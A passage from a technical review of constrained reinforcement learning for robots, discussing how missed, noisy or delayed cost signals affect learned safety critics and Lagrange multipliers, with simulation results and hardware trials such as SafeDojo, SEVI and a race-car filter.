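### Examples of what to avoid

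Sometimes only bad behaviour has been labelled. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses 50 episodes that succeeded at the task but did a lot of harm, along with a larger set of successful episodes with varying amounts of harm. Neither set includes reward or cost values.

OSIL trains a cost model to give the harmful examples a higher total cost than episodes from the mixed set. Training compares five-step excerpts, and a second loss gives steps in the same excerpt similar internal representations. A cost critic then learns to predict future cost from the model's output, and the policy learns to imitate the mixed set while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed its best baseline by a factor of nearly 2.8 across six simulated tasks.

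However, OSIL's final training objective contains no budget. The weight on cost rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones, regardless of the operators' limit. The learned costs also have no fixed unit, so a total of 2 doesn't mean two harmful steps. OSIL could make the arm safer than it was in past episodes, but the operators would still have to count breakages to find out whether the arm stayed within budget.

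The 50 examples also have to cover the relevant kinds of harm. In one task, performance fell steadily as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of examples from 50 to 5. They acknowledge that the robot may not learn to avoid behaviour missing from the examples. If all 50 recordings show the arm tipping over glasses, and hairline cracks are no more common in them than in the mixed set, the model can't learn from the comparisons to assign cracks a cost.

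### Scores from a vision-language model

Tayal and Nambi use the vision-language model to score each frame from 0 to 1 on each of several questions. For two navigation tasks, the questions cover closeness to the nearest obstacle (weight 5), movement towards it (4), contact (5), how much of it is hidden (2) and room to manoeuvre (3). The maximum weighted sum ρ is 19.

They then fit a logistic regression to convert ρ into a safety margin

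ℓ = −(aρ + b)

which is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. For this fit, they copy each episode's single label to all its frames, as RLSF does with segments. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −5. A frame with ρ = 7.4 has a margin of 1.3. If the contact score then rises from 0 to 1, ρ becomes 12.4 and the margin drops to −1.2.

The fit has only two parameters, so it can move the boundary between safe and unsafe but can't correct the order of the frames. If a close but harmless pass scores worse than a quiet crack, calibration won't change that. Three of the five questions, worth 12 of the 19 points, are about the risk of a collision rather than harm that has occurred. Tayal and Nambi address missing criteria by looking for pairs where a safe frame scored as more dangerous than an unsafe one. A larger model then proposes a new question to separate the two. This can help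 with a missing criterion only if some label identifies the unsafe frame.

The margins are the training targets for a safety critic, which predicts the worst margin still to come instead of the total cost:

Q(o, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(o) + γ min{ℓ(o), max over a′ of Q(o′, a′)}

where o is the current image and o′ the next. If Q is above a small threshold, the policy trains only on reward. Otherwise it trains only to raise Q. A multiplier tied to a cost budget still sets the strength of that second update.

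Predicting the worst margin makes the critic sensitive to isolated errors. If glare makes one harmless image look like a collision, the critic can rate every action that leads to that image as unsafe. The scoring model is frozen, so it is likely to repeat the error on similar images, and more episodes won't average the error out.

Tayal and Nambi report a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher, averaged over five navigation and manipulation environments. Because their method changes the critic and the policy update as well as the source of the costs, this result doesn't establish that the scores track true harm. They validate the scores separately and also compare training on rubric scores with training on simple collision signals. That comparison is more relevant to the quality of the scores because the rest of the method stays the same.

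### Why cost critics underestimate

A cost critic can underestimate future harm even if every label is correct. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, and some predictions are low only because of an error in the network. Suppose ten motions all have a true future cost of 2, and the critic's errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten predictions is 1.23 on average. If the policy picks that motion, training carries the low value into the prediction for the previous step. A higher λ strengthens the effect because it gives predicted cost more weight relative to reward.

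*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* identifies such underestimates as a major cause of violations during training. Its method, MICE, stores unsafe states the robot has visited and adds an "intrinsic" cost to states that resemble them. If the arm cracked a glass by reaching quickly past a cup, for example, MICE would add a cost to similar reaches before they did any more damage. This extra cost offsets the critic's underestimates. But MICE can't correct sensor errors, because its memory depends on recorded costs and a crack that the camera missed never enters it.

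### Conservative and uncertainty-aware critics

Another approach is to build an upward bias into the critic's training. One common form adds a term, with weight α, that raises the predicted cost of actions the current policy prefers and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. If π(a) is the current probability of an action and β(a) is its share of the data, the best fit for a single state is

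K(a) = target + α(π(a)/β(a) − 1)

This cost estimate is never below the target when averaged over the policy's actions. It therefore counteracts the policy's tendency to favor actions whose costs are underestimated, provided the targets are correct.

The drawback is that the added cost depends on how new an action is, not on how harmful it is. Suppose a firm grip always cracks the glass and a soft grip never does, so the targets are 1 and 0. The soft grip makes up 10% of the data, but the policy has just learned to use it 80% of the time. With α = 0.1, the predicted cost becomes 0.70 for the soft grip and 0.92 for the firm one. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.22, so the training signal favouring the soft grip is much weaker. With α = 0.2, the predictions are 1.40 and 0.84, and training moves the policy back towards the firm grip, which cracks the glass.

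Li and colleagues found that learning can be slower when predicted costs vary too little between episodes. PbCRL therefore includes a loss term that favours different predicted costs for different episodes. Without this term, the average true cost on Goal was 24.8 midway through training, compared with 18.4 for the full method. The final costs were almost the same, but the return was 20.7 instead of 23.4. Setting the term's weight to ten times the chosen value destabilised training and cut the final return to 6.5.

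They justify the term with a bound showing that the size of the cost gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the learned cost. Raising this upper limit doesn't guarantee a more useful gradient. For example, multiplying every learned cost by ten would raise the limit tenfold without adding any information about which actions are safe.

An uncertainty-aware critic raises its cost estimate only where it has little evidence. One way is to train several critics, as Mohammedalamen and Bowling did with their reward models, and add a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions to the average. If the data contain 1,000 soft grips among 10,000 attempts, the critics should largely agree about the soft grip, so little cost would be added. The conservative formula would still add as much as it does for 10 soft grips among 100 attempts, because it depends only on the proportions.

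This removes much of the unnecessary caution, but disagreement between critics doesn't measure labelling errors. All the critics would predict a cost of 0 for a crack that the camera never detects.

### What the label-noise tests measure

Li and colleagues tested how errors in the preference labels affect the learned costs, on Goal and on Block, a driving task with a blocked road. They scored the results by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the learned costs would have to move to match the distribution of the true costs, so lower is better.

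| Label noise | Goal: PbCRL | Goal: Bradley–Terry | Block: PbCRL | Block: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, 10% noise more than doubled PbCRL's distance, and at 30% it no longer had an advantage over the standard model. On Block, the two models performed about equally well at every noise level up to 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that costs are easier to learn on a highway because lane lines and safe distances define them more clearly.

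The test results don't include whether the trained policies kept to their budgets. This can't be inferred from the distance, which doesn't distinguish a cost that is too high from one that is too low. In the clean-label tests on Goal, where the budget was 20, dead zones of 0.1 and 2 gave similar distances (33.5 and 29.1) but true costs of 27.5 and 16.5. The distance of 36.8 at 10% noise could therefore come from a policy that breaks the budget or from one that is too cautious.

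Burnwal and colleagues measured how wrong examples affect the policy's behavior. On the Point-Circle2 task, OSIL still outperformed all the baselines when they replaced 20% of the harmful examples with episodes from the mixed set. Its performance declined as they raised the share of wrong examples to 50%.

The test is easier than it sounds because the replacements were often harmful too. The harmful examples had an average cost of 248, and the mixed set had an average of 130. Replacing 20% of the examples would lower their average to about 224, and replacing 50% would lower it to about 189. Both averages are still clearly above 130, so a comparison of the two sets would still correctly show that the examples are worse on average.

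Random errors like these mostly increase the number of labels needed. With a miss rate of 40%, for example, RLSF's voting rule would give a harmful step the wrong cost about 15% of the time with 25 labels, but 2% with about 100. More labels don't reduce errors that always affect the same kind of harm.

Suppose the arm tips over 1.4 glasses per episode and cracks 0.6, each on a separate step, for a total of 2 harmful steps. If an inspector misses 30% of both kinds at random, enough correct labels remain for the vote to give every harmful step a cost of 1. An inspector who sees every tipped glass but no cracks also misses 30% of the harm, but then cracks get a cost of 0 and the estimated cost per episode is 1.4 instead of 2. Training can therefore favour grips that crack glasses, just as it favoured the camera's blind spot at the back of the shelf. Neither noise test removes one kind of harm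 from the labels, so neither would reveal this failure.

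## Simulation experiments that degrade the cost signal on purpose

The label-noise tests of PbCRL and OSIL corrupted the data used to train a cost model. A more direct experiment would corrupt the cost itself before it reaches the learner. A simulator can log the exact costs for the experimenter and pass only a degraded copy to the learner. After training, the experimenter can use the log to check whether a policy that met its budget on observed cost also met it on true cost.

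Simulation also makes repeated runs practical. A training run of a million steps would take the real shelf-stacking arm about 28 hours without a pause, and a careful comparison needs dozens of runs. The real arm would also break many glasses during those runs.

### The Real-World RL suite

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. They released the Real-World RL suite, which adds adjustable versions of many of them to existing simulated tasks. They trained two standard algorithms on four of the tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot.

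The suite can delay actions, observations and rewards. Performance fell steadily as action or observation delays increased to 20 steps. Delayed rewards did less damage. On most tasks, performance fell significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps, though the humanoid got worse quickly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can still learn which action earned a late reward, at least on simpler tasks. A cost critic learns similarly from per-step costs, so it may also tolerate moderate delays. But these experiments had no multiplier λ, so they don't cover costs that arrive several λ updates late.

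The suite can also add Gaussian noise to sensor readings, freeze a reading at its last value, or replace it with zero for a number of steps. Frozen and zeroed readings both lowered final performance significantly, although occasional frozen readings did less harm than occasional zeroed ones.

Combining mild versions of the faults sharply reduced performance. Observations and actions were 3 steps late, rewards were 10 steps late, and each sensor had a 1% chance of freezing or dropping out for a step, among other changes. One algorithm's score on the humanoid fell from 934 to 103, and the other's from 788 to 1.3.

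The suite also includes safety constraints, such as limits on the cart's position and acceleration. In the main constraint experiment, the algorithms did not account for these limits, and the researchers counted violations. In another, the researchers added the number of satisfied constraints to the reward with a fixed weight. A higher weight reduced violations, but too high a weight made the robots worse at their tasks. The combined tests did not include the constraints.

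None of these experiments degraded the cost signal. Users can make the constraints stricter or looser, but the manual lists no setting that makes the record of violations less reliable. The suite reports each constraint as an extra observation, marked true if the robot satisfies it. The manual doesn't specify whether the sensor faults also affect these entries. If they do, a dropped entry would read as zero, which means "violated", so the fault would produce a false alarm. In the arm's cost log, where zero means "harmless", the same fault would produce a miss.

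Later work used the suite to train multipliers, but changed the robot instead of the cost. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) consider policies that must work on a robot slightly different from the training robot, such as a cart with a longer pole. They update λ from the worst expected cost over a set of possible dynamics. This can't correct a faulty detector, because if the detector misses 40% of the harm under all of those dynamics, the worst observed cost is also 40% too low.

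### Wrong distances and wrong dynamics in a planner

A planner chooses actions by simulating their consequences. One planning method, the cross-entropy method, samples many random action sequences, keeps the best few, and samples again around those. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) introduces a version that ranks constraints by priority and tests how errors in the constraint signal affect it.

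In the test, a simulated point had to get past a disc to reach a goal without touching the disc or leaving a square workspace. The constraint signal was the estimated distance to each boundary, with negative values for a violation. There were six conditions, with five runs each.

| Condition | Closest distance to goal | Smallest distance to disc | Smallest distance to workspace boundary | Outcome |
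|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 | Arrives through the disc |
| Exact distances | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 | Arrives safely |
| Distances learned by a network | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 | Arrives safely |
| Network trained only on the near side of the disc | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 | Never arrives |
| Exact distances plus Gaussian noise of 0.35 | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | Never arrives |
| Exact distances, but an 80% error in the planner's speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 | Arrives, with violations in 3 of 5 runs |

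Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that errors in the constraint signal make the planner too cautious, while errors in its motion model make it overconfident. When the motion model had the wrong speed, the planner measured distances correctly, but along a path the point didn't follow.

The noise has a mean of zero, and it probably has this effect because the planner scores each eight-step path by its worst step. If the noise is independent at each step and has a standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest of the eight errors averages about −0.5. A path that stays the same distance from the disc then looks on average about half a unit closer than it is. Taking the minimum turns zero-mean noise into a bias, much as the cut-off does in augmented Lagrangian methods.

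The conclusion about caution may not hold for other errors. None of the conditions used a sensor that consistently overestimates distance. If every reading were 1 unit too high, a path that cut up to 1 unit into the disc would look safe. Failing to detect a collision would also make an unsafe path look safe.

In another of their experiments, a simulated robot pushed a block towards a goal with a forbidden zone in the way. With exact distances and priority on avoiding the zone, the robot entered it on 0.5% of steps. When learned networks predicted both the motion and the violations from images, this rose to 10.4%. The result also suggests that imperfect signals can lead to violations, but the test doesn't show how much of the increase came from each kind of prediction.

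These experiments test planning, not the learning of a Lagrange multiplier. The point robot's planner makes a new plan every four steps. Unlike a multiplier, it keeps no running total of violations, so a false alarm affects only the plans made while the alarm lasts.

### Adding image scores to an exact cost

In many driving simulators, the cost stays at zero until the car hits something. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether an image model could provide an earlier warning. They used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text description, such as a car about to hit a barrier. They added its scores to PPO-Lagrangian but left the simulator's cost exact, so the experiment tests an extra, unreliable signal alongside a correct one.

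The danger score enters the multiplier update through a second term:

g = (measured J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)

Here c̄ is the average danger score over the latest batch of episodes, τ is a reference level and η₂ is the weight of the new term. The sign of g determines whether it pushes λ up or down, with a positive g pushing it up. A separate score for how well the image matches descriptions of safe driving adds a small bonus to the reward. A confidence gate shrinks the bonus when the safe and dangerous descriptions match the image about equally well.

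Tetteh and Fleming used the driving simulator MetaDrive, whose harder settings have denser traffic and larger maps, and a second simulator in which a car drives to a goal. They set the cost budget at 25 and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change (points) |
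|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Car driving to a goal | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The improvement on Hard appeared in nine of ten matched pairs of runs, so its direction is fairly credible. Its size is less certain, because when Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings, the catastrophe rate on Hard differed by 8.2 points from the first set. On Easy, the catastrophe rate more than doubled with CLIP. They couldn't identify why, but that comparison used only three runs per method.

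The change in the multiplier update can't explain these results because the new term was far too small. CLIP's scores lie between 0 and 1, so with η₂ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5 the term can't exceed 0.005 in either direction. The gap between measured cost and budget had a median size of 15.2. Across 8,572 logged updates, the term never changed the sign of g. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the updates without it, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

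A larger weight wouldn't have provided a warning either, because averaging over a batch discards the order of events. Suppose the shelf-stacking arm had a perfect detector whose average score was the share of harmful steps, N/200. With η₂ = 100 and τ = 0, the update would settle where N − 2 + 0.5N = 0, or N = 1.33. The operators could get the same result by lowering the budget to 1.33.

The CLIP scores didn't predict collisions. Tetteh and Fleming tested this in a third simulator, where a racing car follows a walled track. Among frames without contact, they used the AUC to measure how well each score separated frames with a collision in the next 1 to 40 steps from the rest. The AUC is the probability that a random frame from the first group has a higher score than a random frame from the second. A useful danger score should have an AUC well above 0.5, but all the AUCs for the CLIP scores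 were between 0.149 and 0.497.

The danger score contained little information about when a collision would happen. If it reliably fell before collisions, it could still serve as a warning with its sign reversed, but the lowest values partly reflected differences between whole episodes. When the researchers standardised the scores within each episode, the range narrowed to 0.322–0.497. The correlation between the danger score and cost also barely changed whether they compared the score with the cost 10 steps earlier or 20 steps later. The researchers didn't repeat this analysis on MetaDrive.

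This leaves the reward bonus as the main difference between the methods, which may have encouraged the car to drive less. On MetaDrive Hard, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, versus 5.2% without it. The confidence gate was nearly always open there, with a median weight of at least 0.90, so a car could collect the bonus without making progress.

The racing task provides stronger evidence of the problem. One set of policies with CLIP had a return of 31.8 near the end of training, but only 0.06 in tests that left out the bonus. None of the 1,000 test episodes completed even one of the track's seven stages. Lower cost partly reflected less driving. Across six groups of policies, average cost had a correlation of 0.978 with distance travelled. Two groups accounted for much of that correlation, though, and cost still varied by a factor of 2.5 among the other four,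 which travelled similar distances.

### Attacks on the policy's observations

Research on robustness often corrupts the policy's observations instead of the cost it receives. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that slightly alters the robot's observed state at each step. The alterations are coupled over time, so they can't change abruptly from one step to the next, but the limit on how fast they can change rises, which lets the attack build up.

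The experiments used simulated balls and cars on two tasks, following a circle and running between boundaries. When a ball trained with an ordinary PID multiplier ran between boundaries, its average cost rose from 4.55 without an attack to 241.54 under the strongest one. TCRL reduced the cost under attack to 1.56 by training a critic on the worst actions that altered observations could provoke. Without that part of the method, the cost was 27.60. The benefit was much smaller for a car following a circle, where the strongest attack raised the ordinary method's cost only to 2.72 and TCRL's cost was 2.38. Another method, trained against an attacker that maximises predicted cost, had a lower cost than TCRL against that attacker in all four combinations of robot and task.

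The recorded cost stays exact throughout. For example, if an attack makes a cup appear 2 cm to the left of its true position, the arm may knock it over, but the system still records the knock. With a cost fault, the arm could locate the cup correctly and still knock it over because the faster motion earns more reward, while the system records a safe step. TCRL's critic wouldn't detect this fault because it builds its worst-case estimate from recorded costs.

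On a real robot, one fault can degrade both the policy's observations and the cost signal. For example, glare can hide a glass from the policy and, if the robot hits the glass, hide the crack from the damage detector. The policy then makes more mistakes while the detector misses more of them. None of these experiments tests that combination.

### Which faults remain untested

A short search of research preprints found no experiment that flips, drops or delays recorded costs at chosen rates, trains a multiplier on the altered costs and reports the true cost. The table lists the closest simulation tests, including some from earlier sections.

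| Fault in the cost signal | Nearest test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Missed costs | Shmueli and Shperberg's multiplier driven by a model that predicted about a third too little cost | A range of fixed miss rates |
| False alarms | Roy and colleagues' impossible constraint, which kept λ rising | A range of false-alarm rates |
| Late costs | Late rewards without a multiplier, and Baelde's lagging cost critic | Late costs in the multiplier update |
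| Unobserved costs | Hidden rewards for a plant-watering robot | Missing costs with a budget |
| Noisy distances | The cross-entropy planner | A multiplier that learns from them |
| Errors that depend on behaviour | None found | Whether training moves a robot into a detector's blind spot |

### The design of a decisive test

An experimenter could run this test with an existing algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, by adding a short function that saves the simulator's original costs and alters them before the algorithm receives them. For episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the earlier formula for N predicts where training should settle.

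| Fault | Predicted true cost per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Miss rate of 40% | 41.7 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 15.2 |
| Both of these | 25.4 |
| False-alarm rate of 3% | None: λ keeps rising |
| A random half of costs missing and recorded as zero | 50 |
| The same half left blank, with the observed total doubled | 25 |
| All costs 100 steps late, with any that arrive after the episode lost | 27.8 if harm is spread evenly |

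The robot has to be able to complete the task, unlike the racing track, and the cost budget has to limit its behaviour. If a policy trained for reward alone had a true cost of 30, a miss rate of 40% would lower its observed cost to 18, which is below the budget, and λ would fall to zero. The true cost would then stay at 30 instead of rising to the predicted 41.7. For the faults in the table, the unconstrained cost should be well above 50.

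One set of runs should corrupt only the multiplier's costs, another only the critic's, and a third both. A constant 40% miss rate in the critic's costs alone should leave the true cost near the budget of 25, because λ can rise to compensate. The same rate in the multiplier's costs alone should raise the true cost to about 41.7. If the critic-only runs also exceeded the budget, that would suggest a problem the formula leaves out, such as slow or unstable learning.

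A test for blind spots could simulate two equally rewarding routes, with the damage detector's miss rate set to 10% on the first and 80% on the second. A matched set of runs would have the same overall miss rate at each stage of training, spread evenly over both routes. If the policy moved to the second route only when that route had the higher miss rate, the blind spot would be the likely cause. Another condition could add glare that affects the policy's camera and the damage detector at the same time.

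For delays across updates, the experimenter would first measure how strongly cost responds to λ, then choose delays on both sides of the limit from the earlier stability calculation. The test should include both the basic update of λ and Adam, which Tetteh and Fleming use. Adam rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so if false alarms keep the measured cost above the budget by a steady amount, it raises λ at about the same speed whether the excess is 5 or 50. The basic update raises λ ten times as fast for an excess of 50 as for an excess of 5.

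The methods being compared must also match in every other setting. On the racing track, policies with CLIP had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for a closely matched version of PPO-Lagrangian and 18.3% for a version with different training settings. Whether CLIP looked better or worse than PPO-Lagrangian therefore depended on which version it was compared with. The experimenter should tune every method on observed cost alone, since operators of a real robot wouldn't have the true cost.

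Three runs per condition would be too few, because with three per method, the one-sided permutation test that Tetteh and Fleming used cannot give a p-value below 0.05. Their ten runs per method on MetaDrive Hard left an uncertainty of about ±9 points, and halving it would take around 40 runs per method.

For each run, researchers should report the true cost, the observed cost, λ and a measure of task progress that excludes any bonus. A policy that does nothing would be a useful baseline, because false alarms could otherwise make a robot that barely moves look like a success.

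## Trials on real robots

Trials on physical robots lack the exact record of harm that a simulator provides, so their results depend on how violations were counted as well as on how the robot behaved.

Where the learning took place also matters. Some researchers train a policy in simulation and use the robot only to test it. Others train the policy on the robot but add a filter that can replace a risky action before the robot carries it out. The theory describes a design that updates a multiplier from costs measured on the robot, and this design has the least evidence from hardware.

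### Training in simulation and testing on hardware

*SafeDojo* trains a vision-language-action policy inside a video model, a network that generates the camera images a series of actions would produce. A much smaller network, the safety head, predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the next eight control steps. The cost of an imagined episode is the average of its 16 highest predictions, so a short collision still produces a high cost in a long, otherwise harmless episode. The multiplier follows the usual update, with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.

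This budget isn't a number of collisions. An episode with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget. The final policy in one simulated test had an average predicted cost of 0.101, but *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this doesn't show that a deployed robot would meet the original constraint.

The safety head learned from simulated episodes, half of them with collisions, and the simulator supplied the contact labels. Its AUC on held-out simulated episodes was between 0.91 and 0.97. The researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task to adapt the system to the real robot. The safety head therefore never trained on a real collision, and the researchers report no accuracy for it on real images.

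The starting value of λ had a large effect because training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates. Even if every predicted cost were zero, each update would lower λ by only 0.01, so twenty updates could bring it from 0.6 to only 0.4. On one simulated task, the share of episodes completed without a collision was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. In another test on the same task, removing the adaptive multiplier reduced safe completions from 48% to 46%, while removing the safety head reduced them to 38%. These results are stronger evidence that predicting costs helps than that adapting λ does.

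The hardware tests used Franka arms on five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster and stacking blocks. A box stood in the robot's path. Each method had ten trials per task, or 50 in total.

| Method | Completed | Completed without touching the box | Completed with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeDojo* | 38 | 35 | 3 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| WoVR (video model, no safety constraint) | 33 | 11 | 22 |
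| WMPO (video model, no safety constraint) | 26 | 9 | 17 |

The comparison with WoVR and WMPO suggests that the predicted costs transferred to the real robot. Those methods also train in a video model, but about two-thirds of their completed runs involved contact.

*SafeDojo* completed 35 trials safely and SafeVLA completed 18. That difference is too large to put down to chance, but it comes mostly from *SafeDojo* completing more tasks. About 8% of its completed runs involved contact, compared with 10% for SafeVLA. The results leave out contact in failed runs, so the number of trials with contact could be anywhere from 3 to 15 for *SafeDojo* and from 2 to 32 for SafeVLA. We can't tell which of the two led to less frequent contact with the box.

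Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, also trained with a multiplier in simulation, then moved the policy to a real gear-assembly task without further training. They report a higher success rate and lower peak contact force. Their update adds a term for the latest change in cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d) + k(J_C − previous J_C))

As long as λ stays above zero, the changes in cost add up to the latest cost minus the first. The extra term therefore works like the proportional term in PID control and damps oscillation in the same way.

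The simulator supplied the costs for all these updates, so the hardware test can show that the policy transfers but not that the multiplier works with a faulty sensor. The convergence proof also assumes that the noise in the gradient estimates averages to zero, and missed contacts would violate that assumption.

Mulkana and colleagues trained their handover policy in simulation without a multiplier, using a reward for gentle contact and a penalty for forces above 50 N. On the real arm, they added a filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 J. This limits its speed to about 0.8 m/s for the 0.93 kg mass they assume. The filter uses the commanded speed rather than the force sensor, so it still works when the sensor misses a contact.

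They describe the energy limit as a guarantee that the force stays below 50 N, but whether it does depends on the stiffness of the contact. If the hand behaves like a spring of stiffness k, stopping a gripper with energy E takes a peak force of √(2Ek). With E = 0.30 J, the force reaches 50 N at a stiffness of about 4,200 N/m and exceeds 50 N if the contact is stiffer. The moving mass may also be larger than 0.93 kg if part of the arm's mass pushes on the hand.

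The measured forces, all below 10 N, are stronger evidence than the guarantee, although the participants may have helped keep them low. Mulkana and colleagues told them to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. In a separate test of 30 reaches, only half ended within 1 cm of the target. The robot might press harder when taking objects from a distracted person.

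### Learning on the robot with a run-time filter

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a Franka arm on hardware to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot on a motherboard. The arm received ten commands a second and had 12 seconds per attempt. It violated a constraint if it entered a keep-out region or pressed too hard.

Before this training began, people marked the first failed step in recorded attempts, and every later step in the attempt also counted as unsafe. A safety critic learned from these labels to predict the risk of a future violation:

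Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)γQ(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The factor 1 − c stops the prediction at the first violation. If a violation is certain three steps ahead and γ is 0.99, the predicted risk now is 0.99³, or about 0.97.

The critic also estimates its own uncertainty, which should be high for actions unlike those in its training data. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. This policy learned from 200 recordings of people steering the arm away from trouble. The design comes from an earlier method, Recovery RL, which switches to a recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high. Shithil and Liu added the uncertainty test.

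They trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested each final policy on 50 attempts. The table shows averages over the three sessions.

| Method | What could trigger recovery | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | No recovery | 71% | 56 |
| SAC | No recovery | 61% | 49 |
| SAC-C (fixed penalty for violations) | No recovery | 70% | 37 |
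| SQRL-style critic | Risk | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI without uncertainty | Risk | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI | Risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

SEVI had 57% fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style filter, which used the same recovery policy. The reductions in the two simulated tasks were smaller, at 30% and 13%. Most of the improvement on hardware came from the uncertainty test, which cut the number of unsafe events from 32 to 15. The standard deviation between sessions was 3 to 5 events for these three methods, so the difference is convincing even with three sessions per method.

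The result is still one unsafe event every 12 minutes. Preparing the filter also required failures, both to train the critic and to set the thresholds. Setting the thresholds alone required 50 failed attempts, more than the roughly 45 unsafe events in all three SEVI sessions combined.

The paper doesn't specify who or what counted the unsafe events during training. Missed events would make the reported totals too low, but the comparison between methods is fairly robust to them. If the counting missed 40% of events under both filters, the true numbers would be about 58 and 25, and the reduction would still be 57%. Even if it missed nothing under the SQRL-style filter, it would have to miss 57% of events under SEVI to erase the difference.

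Shithil and Liu also tested the critic on separate recordings. It flagged 82% of unsafe attempts and 14% of safe ones. With unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, it flagged 57% of unsafe attempts and 9% of safe ones. These rates measure agreement with the human labels, so if both the annotators and the critic missed a damaged connector, the attempt would count as correctly classified.

The uncertainty estimate doesn't measure labelling errors, and neither does disagreement between critics. When the researchers increased the training data for one failure-prone area from 20 attempts to 200, the critic's uncertainty there fell. More examples with the same wrong label would therefore probably lower its uncertainty about a wrong prediction.

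SEVI has no multiplier, and its task policy trains only on reward. But the filter could still steer the policy towards dangerous motions that it fails to detect, because it blocks only the ones it detects. The experiments didn't test for this.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) used a different filter on a remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres and received 60 commands a second. It started with a cautious "prior policy" from a simulator and learned a faster policy on the real track.

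The filter keeps a running total of the discounted cost in each episode. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the car takes that action and then follows the prior policy. The forecast is higher when several learned models of the car give different predictions of what will happen next. If the total plus the forecast reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over.

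In five repeated training runs, the car's reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and the average recorded cost stayed within the budget throughout. Wendl and colleagues also prove that their method keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget with high probability. The proof assumes, among other things, that the prior policy is safe and that the true dynamics lie within the models' error bounds.

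The running total makes this filter sensitive to missed costs. Suppose the shelf-stacking arm used it with a budget of 2. After one breakage, the arm should have 1 left, but if the camera missed the breakage, the filter would still allow 2. The error would last until the end of the episode.

The car's cost depends on its position and speed. When the car is within a set radius of a tyre, the cost is its kinetic energy, so a fast collision has a higher cost than a gentle one. Leaving the track area has a cost of 1. The cost doesn't rely on a contact sensor, which could miss a collision, but the measured position can be wrong or late. Wendl and colleagues mention delays in the motion-capture measurements.

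A delay affects the filter more than the score. If positions arrive three steps late and the car drives at 3 m/s, the filter reacts after the car has travelled another 15 cm. But the recorded path has the same shape, so the episode's total cost barely changes. A constant position error could affect both. If the system placed the car 5 cm to the left of its true position, the car could clip a tyre on its right while the recorded positions showed a gap.

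### Updating a multiplier from costs measured on hardware

None of these trials used new costs measured on the robot to update a multiplier during training. The closest was a second experiment with the race car, in which Wendl and colleagues recorded 25,000 steps (roughly ten minutes) of real driving and trained a new prior policy on them offline. They enforced the cost constraint with a multiplier method and added a penalty to the cost wherever the learned model was uncertain.

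The car then improved on this policy over five training runs and again kept its average recorded cost within the budget. This suggests that a multiplier method can produce a cautious starting policy from a small amount of real data. But the dataset was fixed, so the policy couldn't change which costs the sensors recorded. Once the car started learning online, the filter replaced the multiplier.

The SAC-C sessions in the USB experiment penalized violations while the arm was learning and had 24% fewer unsafe events than ordinary SAC. The penalty was fixed, however, so a missed event couldn't lower it as it could lower a multiplier.

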